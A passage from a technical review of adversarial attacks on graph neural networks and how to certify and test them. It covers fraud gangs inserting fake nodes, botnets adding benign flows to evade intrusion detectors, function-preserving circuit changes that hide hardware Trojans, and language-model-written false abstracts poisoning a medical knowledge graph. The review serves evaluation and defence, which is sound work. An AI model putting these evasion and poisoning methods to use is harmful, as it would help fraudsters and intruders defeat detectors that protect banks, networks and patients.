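where i runs over the labelled nodes and K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network treats two nodes. K depends on the architecture, the graph and the features but not on the labels. Finding the weights α_i is a convex problem, so a solver can treat "the model has been trained on these labels" as a set of constraints and search over which labels the attacker changes.

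Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues used this idea to certify GNNs against poisoned node features and then against poisoned labels. The label certificate, LabelCert, is exact for an infinitely wide network, so if it fails to certify a prediction, some permitted change to the labels would alter that prediction. Deployed networks have finite width, so for them the result is only an approximation of unknown accuracy.

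The method is also limited to 100 to 200 training labels, according to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, which compares it with ST-GPA on a two-class version of Cora ML. If the attacker could change 5% of the labels, the certified accuracy was 68.7% for LabelCert and 66.5% for ST-GPA, a difference well within the variation between runs. At 10%, it was 32.6% for LabelCert and 36.2% for ST-GPA. LabelCert's low accuracy at 10% can't be due to a loose proof, so the wide network itself must be fragile when an attacker can change that many labels.

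### Backdoor certificates

A certificate against backdoors has to limit both the changes to the training data and the trigger added at test time. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set four limits: the number of altered training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. Their method trains repeatedly on random samples of the data with added noise and combines the predictions. The operator can then plot which combinations of the four limits are certified, instead of reporting a single radius.

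The method is designed for classifiers in general, not specifically for graphs. It assumes an attacker can replace training examples but not insert or delete them. In a payment graph, one false payment changes the neighbourhoods of several accounts, so it could count as many altered examples.

### Changes outside the stated kind

A certificate guarantees a prediction only against the changes it covers. If P's prediction is certified against 20 additions, the guarantee doesn't extend to 21, and a certificate against deletions may give no protection against even one new payment. Smoothing over existing pairs of accounts doesn't cover new accounts, so most of the certificates above would not cover the attack in which a fraud ring planted a backdoor by opening groups of four accounts.

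The proof for ST-GPA also assumes that nobody has altered the node features, which every GNN in the ensemble uses and which determine the part each edge is assigned to. If a fraudster can edit the description of one account, all of that account's payments may move to different parts, and every GNN receives the false description. The edge budget would then no longer limit how many votes can change.

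Certificates also apply only to graphs near the one the operator has. If an attacker has already manipulated that graph, the certificates may cover fewer predictions, as in *EvA*, and may even certify wrong ones as robust.

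## Tests on fraud, security and medical systems

Attack budgets on citation networks count a link between any two papers as one change. In most applications, a person has to act in the world to change the graph, which takes resources and has side effects. For example, an account holder has to send a payment, or a chip designer has to draw a wire.

### Changes that are possible in the world

An attacker who has taken over a machine in a company's network can send extra traffic but can't erase traffic that a protected monitoring system has recorded. In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) therefore allow only added traffic. They also require that the original attack still works, that the new traffic looks plausible to a person inspecting it, and that ordinary filters don't stop it, so they leave out connections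 with a forged sender address, which many networks block.

Attacks in other fields also face practical limits. A malicious program must still run after the attacker has disguised it, so the attack in *Semantics-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* inserts only instructions that don't change what the program does. In a payment network, an account holder can send money to another account but can't make that account send money back.

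These limits shrink the set F of pairs that the attacker may alter. For a fraudster, F contains only absent edges that start at an account under the fraudster's control. A budget in money also describes the attacker better than a count of edges:

$$\sum_k c_k\, n_k \le C$$

where n_k is the number of actions of kind k, c_k is the price of one such action and C is the money available. If a payment costs $1 in fees and a fake account costs $50, then $100 buys 100 payments from P, or one fake account and 50 payments. Most published tests still count nodes and edges, so an operator has to work out the prices.

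### Rare labels and unequal errors

Fraud is usually rare, so accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud detector. In the medical insurance data used in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024), about 1% of claims are fraudulent (1,264 of 122,792). Suppose a bank has a million accounts, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its detector finds 900 of these and wrongly flags 5,000 legitimate accounts. An attack then hides 600 of the 900. Accuracy falls only from 99.49% to 99.43%, but the share of fraud detected falls from 90% to 30%.

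The two kinds of error also have different costs. If a missed fraud costs the bank $2,000 and a false alarm costs $20, the attack raises the cost of errors from $300,000 to $1.5 million. The bank could catch some of the hidden fraud by flagging more accounts, but it would then pay for more false alarms. A useful test therefore reports both the detection rate (the share of harmful cases found) and the number of false alarms.

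Labels may also arrive late. A bank often learns about a fraudulent payment only when a customer complains weeks afterwards, and until then the detection rate for recent payments is unknown. This problem does not appear in experiments on public datasets, because their labels are complete before the experiment starts.

### Fraud gangs

Choi and colleagues simulated gangs that add fake nodes to a graph so that a detector no longer recognises their existing fraud. They used insurance claims from an unnamed company, spam reviews on Yelp and fake news articles shared on Twitter. The attacker saw the whole graph and some of the labels but not the detector. The attack, MonTi, took place after the detector had been trained and used a surrogate model to choose the features and edges of all the fake nodes at once.

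The attack added fake nodes equal to about 5% of the combined number of nodes in the gang and its direct neighbours for reviews and news, and 20% for insurance, with a cap for large gangs. By the paper's formula, each fake review could have up to about 84 edges, and each fake insurance claim up to about seven. The table gives the percentage of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that three specialised fraud detectors missed before and after the attack, when the attack used a GCN as its surrogate.

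| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake news | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
| Spam reviews | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
| Insurance claims | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

The attack did great damage to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on news and reviews, but much less on insurance claims, even though the gangs could add relatively more nodes there. PC-GNN missed more than half of the fake news and spam even without an attack.

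The low figures may partly reflect a weak search. CARE-GNN missed 31.9% of the spam reviews when the surrogate was another CARE-GNN, compared with 55.6% in the table, where the surrogate was a GCN. The better-informed attacker did less damage, as with the adaptive attack on RobustGCN.

Large gangs gained the most from the attack. On the news data, the share that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for gangs with at most ten nodes in their neighbourhood, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those with more than 1,000. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are a particular threat. However, the smallest gangs could add only one fake node each, while the budget for larger gangs grew with their neighbourhood up to the cap, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of budget.

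It is also unclear whether a real gang could carry out these attacks. In the news data, each article is a list of 768 numbers, and an edge joins two articles that several of the same users have shared. MonTi sets the numbers freely within the range found in the data, and nothing guarantees that an article with those numbers could exist. It also adds edges individually, whereas in reality users who share a fake article link it to every other article that enough of them have shared, including ones that may expose the gang.

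In one of the paper's variations, the attacker had to copy the features of randomly chosen real articles into the fake ones instead of choosing features freely. GAGA then missed 25.7% of the fake news, compared with 43.7% under the full attack in that experiment, while CARE-GNN still missed 78.2%. GAGA's apparent weakness therefore depends largely on features that a gang might be unable to produce.

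These tests ran published detectors on stored data. They show that adding fake nodes can, in principle, hide fraud from several kinds of detector, but the damage varies too much between datasets to predict what would happen at a particular insurer.

### Intrusion detection

Venturi and colleagues tested detectors on two public collections of recorded network traffic. CTU-13 contains botnet activity in a medium-sized network, and ToN-IoT contains various attacks on internet-connected devices. The first detector, E-GraphSAGE, represents each endpoint (an IP address and port number) as a node and each flow (a recorded communication) as an edge, then classifies the edges as malicious or harmless. The second, LineGraphSAGE, represents each flow as a node and connects flows that share an endpoint.

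The attacker controlled some computers but couldn't see the detector, its settings or its predictions. The most damaging attack added between one and 20 harmless flows from each compromised computer to random destinations, using no surrogate model or optimisation. E-GraphSAGE detected 93% of the botnet traffic on average without the attack, but missed most of it with one extra flow per computer. LineGraphSAGE was more robust, though its detection rate fell below 50% in most of the botnet tests with more than five extra flows per computer.

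Both models had withstood an older attack that changed the duration and size of the malicious flows. The same attack reduced the detection rate of a random forest, a common model that looks at each flow separately, to about 10% on CTU-13. Using the graph therefore protected the detectors from this attack, although it also exposed them to a different kind of manipulation.

The successful attack adds one new communication per compromised endpoint, although the paper describes it as a single new communication from the compromised nodes. The test data for a botnet called Menti contain 201 compromised endpoints, so the attack added 201 flows to a graph of 8,558. For the Neris botnet, it added 13,755. The attack may still take little effort, because one infected computer can use many ports and so account for many endpoints.

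The comparison between attacks also depends on how many flows each one added. Venturi and colleagues found that communicating with new endpoints outside the existing graph was less effective, and that large drops required at least 100 new endpoints. But each new endpoint received at most 20 flows in total, so an attack with one new endpoint was far smaller than one that added a flow at every compromised endpoint.

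Denial-of-service traffic in ToN-IoT was an exception, as even 20 extra flows per endpoint had no visible effect on its detection. The paper suggests that having only 202 compromised endpoints limited the attacker, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the attack worked on Menti with almost the same number. The denial-of-service data have about 23 malicious flows per compromised endpoint, compared with only one in Menti. A few harmless flows may have had less influence on the busier endpoints, just as one payment has less influence on an account with many neighbours.

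A later study by the same group, *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, tried to defend E-GraphSAGE with adversarial training. It first trained the model on ordinary traffic, then added copies of harmless flows with both ends moved to endpoints that had very few connections. For Menti, the average detection rate under the strongest type of attack rose from 2.7% to 92.6%. On unaltered CTU-13 traffic, the average rate also rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.3%.

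The gain came with more false alarms. In CTU-13, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 98.0% to 97.4%. The drop looks negligible because the test data contain one malicious flow for every ten harmless ones. Those averages imply about 19 false alarms per 10,000 harmless flows before the repair and 25 after it. In a network with only one malicious flow per 10,000 harmless ones, almost all alarms would be false with either version, and the repaired version would raise about a third more false alarms.

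The repaired detector has also been tested only against the attacks from the earlier study, and its training examples closely resemble the most damaging of these. The paper warns that adversarial training generally works against predictable attacks similar to the training examples. An attacker who knows how the operator trained the model might add flows with different features or between different endpoints, which the paper doesn't test.

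The two studies used real recordings, so they couldn't test whether the additional traffic would trigger a firewall or attract an analyst's attention in a live network. Each detector had also been trained on the kind of malicious traffic it had to find, an advantage it wouldn't have against new malware. The experiments are good evidence that these detectors rely on neighbourhoods an intruder can change, but they don't estimate how often an intrusion would succeed.

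### Social bots

Bot detectors classify accounts on social networks as human or automated. In *RoBCtrl*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier attacks for assuming that an attacker can alter any account or connection. Their attacker controls 200 bots and can only add connections from these bots. Of the 200, 50 are new accounts with features imitated from existing accounts. The attacker chooses which connections to add by reinforcement learning, which improves decisions by trial and error, using a GCN as surrogate.

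On TwiBot-20, a public dataset with 229,580 accounts, the attack budget was 4% of the edges, or roughly 46 new connections per bot. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three detectors before and after the attack, and the accuracy of labelling every account as human.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | "All human" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwiBot-20 | 79.1 → 71.9 | 85.5 → 54.1 | 85.4 → 84.0 | 44.3 |
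| MGTAB-Large | 83.3 → 70.8 | 83.4 → 72.2 | 86.5 → 84.6 | 73.1 |
| Cresci-15 | 91.8 → 63.2 | 92.0 → 48.2 | 95.1 → 56.6 | 36.8 |
| MGTAB | 78.5 → 76.1 | 73.0 → 72.2 | 85.7 → 83.4 | 73.1 |

The last column (calculated from all labelled accounts, so the test sets may differ slightly) shows that accuracy can be misleading. On MGTAB-Large, a seemingly moderate drop of 12.5 points left the GCN with 70.8% accuracy, lower than it would get by labelling every account human. On MGTAB, the GAT did no better than that baseline even before the attack, so its drop of less than one point isn't evidence of robustness. Yang, Zeng and colleagues report only accuracy in these tests, so we can't tell whether the attack made the detectors miss bots or flag humans, which a platform would handle very differently.

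The attack budget also differed between the datasets. In a separate test on Cresci-15, the attack added 15% to 25% more edges, while on MGTAB it added at most 1%. This probably explains part of the difference in results. The main results come from a single random seed, and in repeated runs on Cresci-15, accuracy after the attack had a standard deviation of roughly nine to ten points.

The attacker's control is fairly realistic, but their knowledge is less so, because they see the graph and the accounts' features. A bot operator can collect some of this from public profiles but would rarely have all of it. The features of the new accounts raise the same difficulty as the fake news articles. *My Brother Helps Me* (2023), an earlier attack that places one new bot next to an existing one, requires the attacker to convert the chosen features back into the attributes of a real account. It also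 requires both bots to escape detection, because an operator who loses a new bot for every one saved gains little.

*RoBCtrl* tested its attack on standard GNNs trained on public data. A social network would also have private data, such as login times and device details, that might expose bots whose connections look normal.

### Chip design

Companies that design chips often rely on outside firms for manufacturing and parts of the design. This exposes them to hardware Trojans, which are hidden circuits that leak secrets or disable the chip, and to competitors copying their designs. A circuit can be represented as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as edges. *NetDeTox* (2025) describes GNNs that search this graph for Trojans or compare two circuits to detect copying.

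An attacker can't add edges to a circuit at random. In *AttackGNN*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2024) give the example of a circuit that adds binary numbers. One extra wire makes its result wrong and connects two outputs to the same input, which breaks circuit design rules. Their attack therefore uses only transformations that preserve the circuit's function and obey the design rules, and it selects them using reinforcement learning. The attacker can submit circuits to the model and see its predictions but has no access to its weights or training labels.

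The attack succeeded on all tested circuits against five published GNNs, whose reported accuracies or detection rates were roughly 90% to 99%. It also disguised copies of two processor designs, MIPS and IBEX, and a Trojan that leaks an encryption key. Two of the five GNNs are tools for attackers. One reverse-engineers circuits, and the other recovers the secret keys that designers use to protect them. Fooling those two helps the designer, so the attack harms chip security in only three of the five cases.

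The threat model lets an attacker alter any number of gates or wires, as long as the circuit keeps its function and obeys the design rules. A certificate against 20 edge changes would therefore offer little protection, because one permitted transformation could alter more than 20 edges. A certificate for this setting would have to cover all circuits with the same function, which is a much larger and less regular set.

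This attack produces a working circuit, so it is closer to practical use than attacks that rely on invented reviews or accounts. The main uncertainty is whether an attacker could get the many answers it needs from the detector, which is easy with a published model but perhaps not with a customer's private checking tool. The tests show that these five models are unsafe as the only check on an untrusted design, but they don't measure how much protection a private tool would give when combined with other inspections.

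An outsider who can influence the training data may not need such queries later. Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, report that, with minor changes to the circuit, a backdoor hid Trojans from a GNN in every case. They call for more research into robustness before anyone uses GNNs in security-critical applications.

### False medical literature

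Attackers can also manipulate a graph through the documents used to build it. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues built a knowledge graph of drugs, diseases and genes from 3,818,528 medical papers. They tested whether one false abstract, written by a language model, could make a drug appear relevant to a disease. A company might do this to promote its product.

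The attack works only if a program extracts a false relation from the abstract and an embedding model that learns from the altered graph ranks the drug higher. The researchers tested these steps separately. Adding one false link directly to the graph raised the share of drugs in the top ten for the target disease from 1.9% to 64.3%. To test the extraction step, they took real abstracts and swapped in the names of a drug and a disease that had no link in the graph. At least 30% of these pairs became linked. If the two steps were independent, such crude abstracts would bring only about one drug in five into the top ten.

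False abstracts from the full system, Scorpius, promoted a drug for one disease nearly as well as adding the link directly. Promoting a drug for all diseases at once was much harder. According to the paper's abstract, Scorpius moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. That is higher than the 64.3% for direct links, which the researchers treat as the upper limit of what a false text can achieve, so the 71.3% probably refers to a narrower group of pairs.

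They also trained a filter that removes suspicious links before the ranking. The attack had a clear effect when the filter was lenient or moderate and a smaller one when it was strict. But a strict filter may also discard true links. This error is also serious in medicine, because a scientist could overlook a treatment that works. A separate filter that used GPT-4 to judge the abstracts let through 78.2% of the false ones even at a strict setting.

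Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones, which fits the earlier finding that nodes with few edges are the most vulnerable. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. An operator could therefore reduce the risk by giving less weight to relations whose only source is an unreviewed paper, but would then learn about new results later.

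The researchers tested a replica, a graph they built from real papers with existing tools, and added the false abstracts themselves. The experiment suggests that a similar automated pipeline could move the wrong drug up its ranking after processing one false paper. It didn't test whether a preprint server would accept the paper, or whether a scientist who saw the drug in the ranking would believe the result after reading the source.

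### Evidence from systems in use

None of these five groups of experiments attacked a detector or ranking system in live use. A live system could be harder to defeat, because other checks and human reviewers supplement the model, and a platform may close suspicious accounts before the attack is finished. But it could also be easier, because a real fraudster can try again and learns something each time a payment goes through or an account stays open, whereas the intruder in the traffic experiments never saw a prediction.

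Real adversaries do adapt to detection. Choi and colleagues cite recent observations that fraudsters increasingly work in organised groups, and the detectors they tested were designed for fraudsters who imitate honest users or connect to them. Yang, Zeng and colleagues note that malicious bots interact with ordinary users to disguise themselves. This behaviour changes the graph in much the same way as the attacks above, but it doesn't show that anyone has calculated which connections would fool a particular graph model.

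The studies also include no documented attack on a graph model in use, but this is weak evidence of safety. A successful evasion leaves a fraudulent account labelled "legitimate", so the case is missing from the records an operator would search. Companies may also keep the cases they do find confidential, because a public report could embarrass them and help other attackers.

A bank that discovers a missed fraud may still not recognise it as an attack. P's payment to S could be an attempt to mislead the model or an ordinary purchase. The bank could delete P's recent payments from a copy of the graph and run the model again. If the prediction changes to "fraudulent", those payments caused the miss, but the test doesn't show why P made them.

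That test only works for fraud the bank already knows about. To estimate how much fraud the model misses, the bank would have to investigate a random sample of the accounts the model has cleared. If one in 1,000 of these is fraudulent, a sample of 3,000 contains three fraudulent accounts on average and has about a 5% chance of containing none.

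## Deciding whether a model is ready to deploy

The bank could release its detector without attacking it first and rely on later investigations to find the fraud it misses. The argument for testing first has four premises:

1. High accuracy on clean data doesn't rule out very low accuracy on a manipulated graph.
2. Some people can edit the graph and have a motive to do so.
3. Harm can occur before any labels reveal it.
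4. Manipulated data can keep doing damage after the operator retrains the model.

The premises about accuracy and motive imply that someone may exploit a weakness that an ordinary test can't reveal, and those about late labels and retraining imply that finding it after release is expensive.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about clean accuracy has the most evidence. In tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, changing at most 5% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML to 24% or less. Clean accuracy can mislead even without an attacker. Guo and colleagues tested BGRL, a model that learns from unlabelled graphs, on molecules that may block a certain enzyme. It scored 85.3 when the test molecules were a random sample, but 61.7 when their core structures differed from those in training. Guessing would score 50. The premise doesn't apply to an MLP, though, if the attacker can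 change only edges.

Whether anyone can and wants to edit the graph depends on the application. Anyone with a bank account can add to a payment graph, and fraudsters gain by avoiding detection. A drug company that predicts the toxicity of its own molecules has no obvious adversary, and it would probably learn more by testing the model on unfamiliar molecules than by attacking it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) state in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that researchers have demonstrated attacks on machine learning under real-world conditions, but the examples in their introduction, such as misread stop signs, don't involve graphs. The case for expecting attacks on graph models rests mainly on motive and access. An operator can check both by listing who can create nodes and edges, how much money and effort that takes, and what they would gain.

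Late labels matter most when losses accumulate quickly. If customers report fraud after six weeks and an attack hides $50,000 of it per day, the bank loses $2.1 million before the first complaint. Late labels are less of a problem for a social network that suggests friends, because it sees within hours whether people accept the suggestions. It could try the model on 1% of its users first, but such a trial would not detect an attacker who waits for the full release.

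Experiments by Ngo and colleagues support the premise about retraining. On Cora, six optimised attacks that each changed one edge per target made a GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of the targets, and 29% to 33% after retraining on the altered graph. The slight rise may only reflect differences between training runs, but retraining didn't repair the damage, because the false edge was still in the graph. If the bank trains each monthly model on the past year's payments, one false payment can influence twelve models. Deleting the false edges before retraining would help, but the bank would have to recognise them first.

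The argument also assumes that a test is worth its cost. Suppose the bank puts the chance of the $2.1 million attack at 5%, and a $40,000 test would let it find and repair the weakness half the time. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × $2.1 million = $52,500, so the test is worth running. If the chance is 3%, the expected saving is $31,500, which is less than the test costs. The calculation is rough because banks have little data for estimating this chance, but it shows why an online library that sorts papers by subject may reasonably skip the more expensive tests.

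### Objections to testing first

One objection is that attackers with full knowledge of a model are rare. Ngo and colleagues call such white-box access "often unrealistic", and Mujkanovic and colleagues concede that a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. A bank that insists on robustness against such an attacker may reject a detector that would have worked well.

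However, the bank can't be sure how much an attacker will learn. Employees change jobs, suppliers sell the same software to several customers, and a fraudster can learn from each payment that goes through. Research on images also gives reason to distrust defences tested only against weaker attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues cite one study that got around ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and another that broke seven of nine defences. The bank should therefore run both transfer attacks and an adaptive attack. The adaptive result deserves more weight the longer attackers can keep trying and the more they stand to gain.

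Attack tests can find failures, which is enough to reject a model, but they can't prove that there are none. Certificates can provide that proof for some predictions. Passing a test is stronger evidence if the attack has been shown to work. To check this, the tester can run the same attack code on an undefended GCN, or on a copy of the detector with its defence switched off. If the attack does little damage there, the test is probably faulty.

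Operators also need monitoring after release, because attackers change their methods and no test covers an attack outside its threat model. But monitoring can't replace testing, because the labels it relies on may arrive only after the money is gone, as described above. Tests can also make monitoring more effective by showing what to look for. If the most damaging attack links new accounts to very busy ones, the bank can count such links each week and investigate a sudden increase.

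### A test procedure

The following order puts most of the cheap tests first, so that a bad model fails before anyone spends days on it.

1. State the threat model and the tolerable loss. Write down which edges an attacker can add or remove, at what cost and with what knowledge. Then turn the loss into a required score. If the bank faces 1,000 fraudulent accounts a month, loses $2,000 on each one it misses and can bear a loss of $1 million, the detector must find at least 50% of them under attack. The bank should fix this figure before it sees any results.

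2. Tune the model exactly as for real use. As in the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, keep the test nodes out of the choice of settings and repeat the procedure on several random splits. A model that will score future accounts needs a split by date as well. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained on papers published up to 2010 and tested on papers from 2017 onwards.

3. Measure a graph-free baseline, such as an MLP that uses only the node features. If the GNN is barely more accurate on clean data, the operator can drop the graph and avoid the risk from false edges altogether.

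4. Run random noise and naive attacks. Guo and colleagues deleted 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the edges, which shows whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. Noisy features need a separate test. A naive attack, such as linking each target to a hub, gives the optimised attacks a score to beat.

5. Run transfer attacks from an undefended surrogate. Greedy attacks save time here because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, one run with a large budget also contains the attack for every smaller budget.

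6. Build an adaptive attack on the complete model, including any filters and other defences. For each budget, keep the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced so far, including the naive one.

7. Test poisoning if the system retrains. Mujkanovic and colleagues consider evasion most relevant to inductive learning and poisoning most relevant to transductive learning. A bank that scores new accounts every day and retrains every month needs to test both. It should also retrain on the unaltered graph with new random seeds, so that it can subtract the errors that retraining causes without an attack.

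8. Compute certificates where feasible. They must apply to the model that makes the real decisions and to the changes in the threat model. On a large network, the bank could certify a random sample of accounts.

9. Report the results by node group, for instance by number of edges and age of account. Suppose the detector is 80% accurate under attack for established accounts, which make up 90% of the total, and 20% accurate for new ones. The average is 74%, but a fraudster who can open a new account faces the detector that is right 20% of the time.

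10. Repeat the tests after changes. The quick ones can run after every retraining. A new architecture, a new defence or a newly published attack calls for another adaptive test, and a new payment service may change the threat model itself.

Noise tests, naive attacks and transfer attacks mostly need computing time. An adaptive attack needs someone who understands the defence, preferably someone who didn't build it. An operator without such a person can still run the other tests, but should describe the result as robustness to standard attacks.

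### A decision with upper and lower bounds

Suppose the bank tests its detector on 1,000 accounts that it knows to be fraudulent. The attacker may make up to five extra payments from each account, and the tests attack each account separately. After the strongest attack on each one, the detector still classifies 620 correctly, or 62%. Certificates cover 300 of these, or 30% of the total. Worst-case accuracy on these accounts, which here is the detection rate under attack, therefore lies between 30% and 62%. With a loss of $2,000 per missed account, three possible requirements lead to three different decisions:

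| Required accuracy | Tolerable loss per 1,000 fraudulent accounts | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | $600,000 | Fails, because attacks have already reduced accuracy to 62% |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | Undecided, because 50% lies between the bounds |
| 25% | $1,500,000 | Passes, because certificates guarantee 30% |

Sampling error doesn't change these decisions. With 1,000 accounts, the margin of error is about three percentage points for each bound, so the 62% could be 65% and the 30% could be 27%. If the requirement were 60%, it would be too close to the upper bound to tell with any confidence whether the model fails or the result is undecided.

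Whether the detector meets the 50% requirement depends on the 320 accounts that no attack has flipped and no certificate covers. It passes if the bank can certify at least 200 of them, and fails if a stronger attack flips at least 121. Either at least 200 of these accounts are safe or at least 121 are vulnerable, but the bank may not have a good enough proof or attack to find out which.

Without waiting for an answer, the bank could hold payments from new accounts for a day or limit their number, so that attackers can make only two extra payments before the detector runs. With this smaller attack budget, the certificates may cover more accounts. The bank could also use the detector only to suggest cases to investigators while the old system keeps making the decisions. If it can do neither, the 50% requirement doesn't justify release, because the bank set that figure as the largest loss it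 could accept.

The graph-free baseline can also affect the choice. Suppose an MLP detects 45% of the same accounts. If its features don't depend on payments, extra payments don't change its predictions, so its worst-case accuracy is also 45%. If the requirement were 40%, the MLP would pass and the result for the GNN would be undecided, even though the GNN might well be better. The bank could also run both models and flag an account if either does. This guarantees a detection rate of at least 45% against extra payments and keeps the benefits of the graph, but it produces more false alarms.

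### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of only those systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which predates the amendments of July 2026, requires an "appropriate" level of all three throughout a system's lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs.

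Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for clean accuracy or accuracy under attack, and it doesn't specify which attack or attack budget to test with. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider of a graph model therefore has to choose an appropriate level and be able to defend it. A record of the procedure above would be useful evidence.

The Act has two main routes to high-risk status. One covers AI that is, or is part of, a product under EU safety legislation, such as a medical device. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness,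 except those used to detect financial fraud. The bank's fraud detector would therefore probably not be high-risk on that ground, but a GNN that used the same payments to score loan applicants probably would be.

These rules will apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also moves machinery to a separate regime, in which similar requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

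Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital that explains the exemption doesn't mention retraining, so a model that is retrained every month may not stay exempt.

Providers of new systems have a reason to plan their retraining in advance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's initial assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider could describe the retraining schedule in that assessment, along with the robustness tests each new version must pass. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the Commission must publish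 guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (current edition March 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, it lists evasion, targeted poisoning and backdoors as integrity violations, in which the system gives wrong outputs chosen by the attacker. It also lists data poisoning as an availability violation, which fits an attack like Metattack that makes a model useless for everyone.

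An operator can use these categories to check a threat model for gaps. Privacy attacks, for example, include extracting a copy of the model. The procedure above doesn't test for extraction, but a fraudster with such a copy would know almost as much about the model as a white-box attacker.

The taxonomy is voluntary guidance. It doesn't set a numerical threshold or recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. A bank that follows both documents would still have to choose the 25%, 50% or 70% itself.
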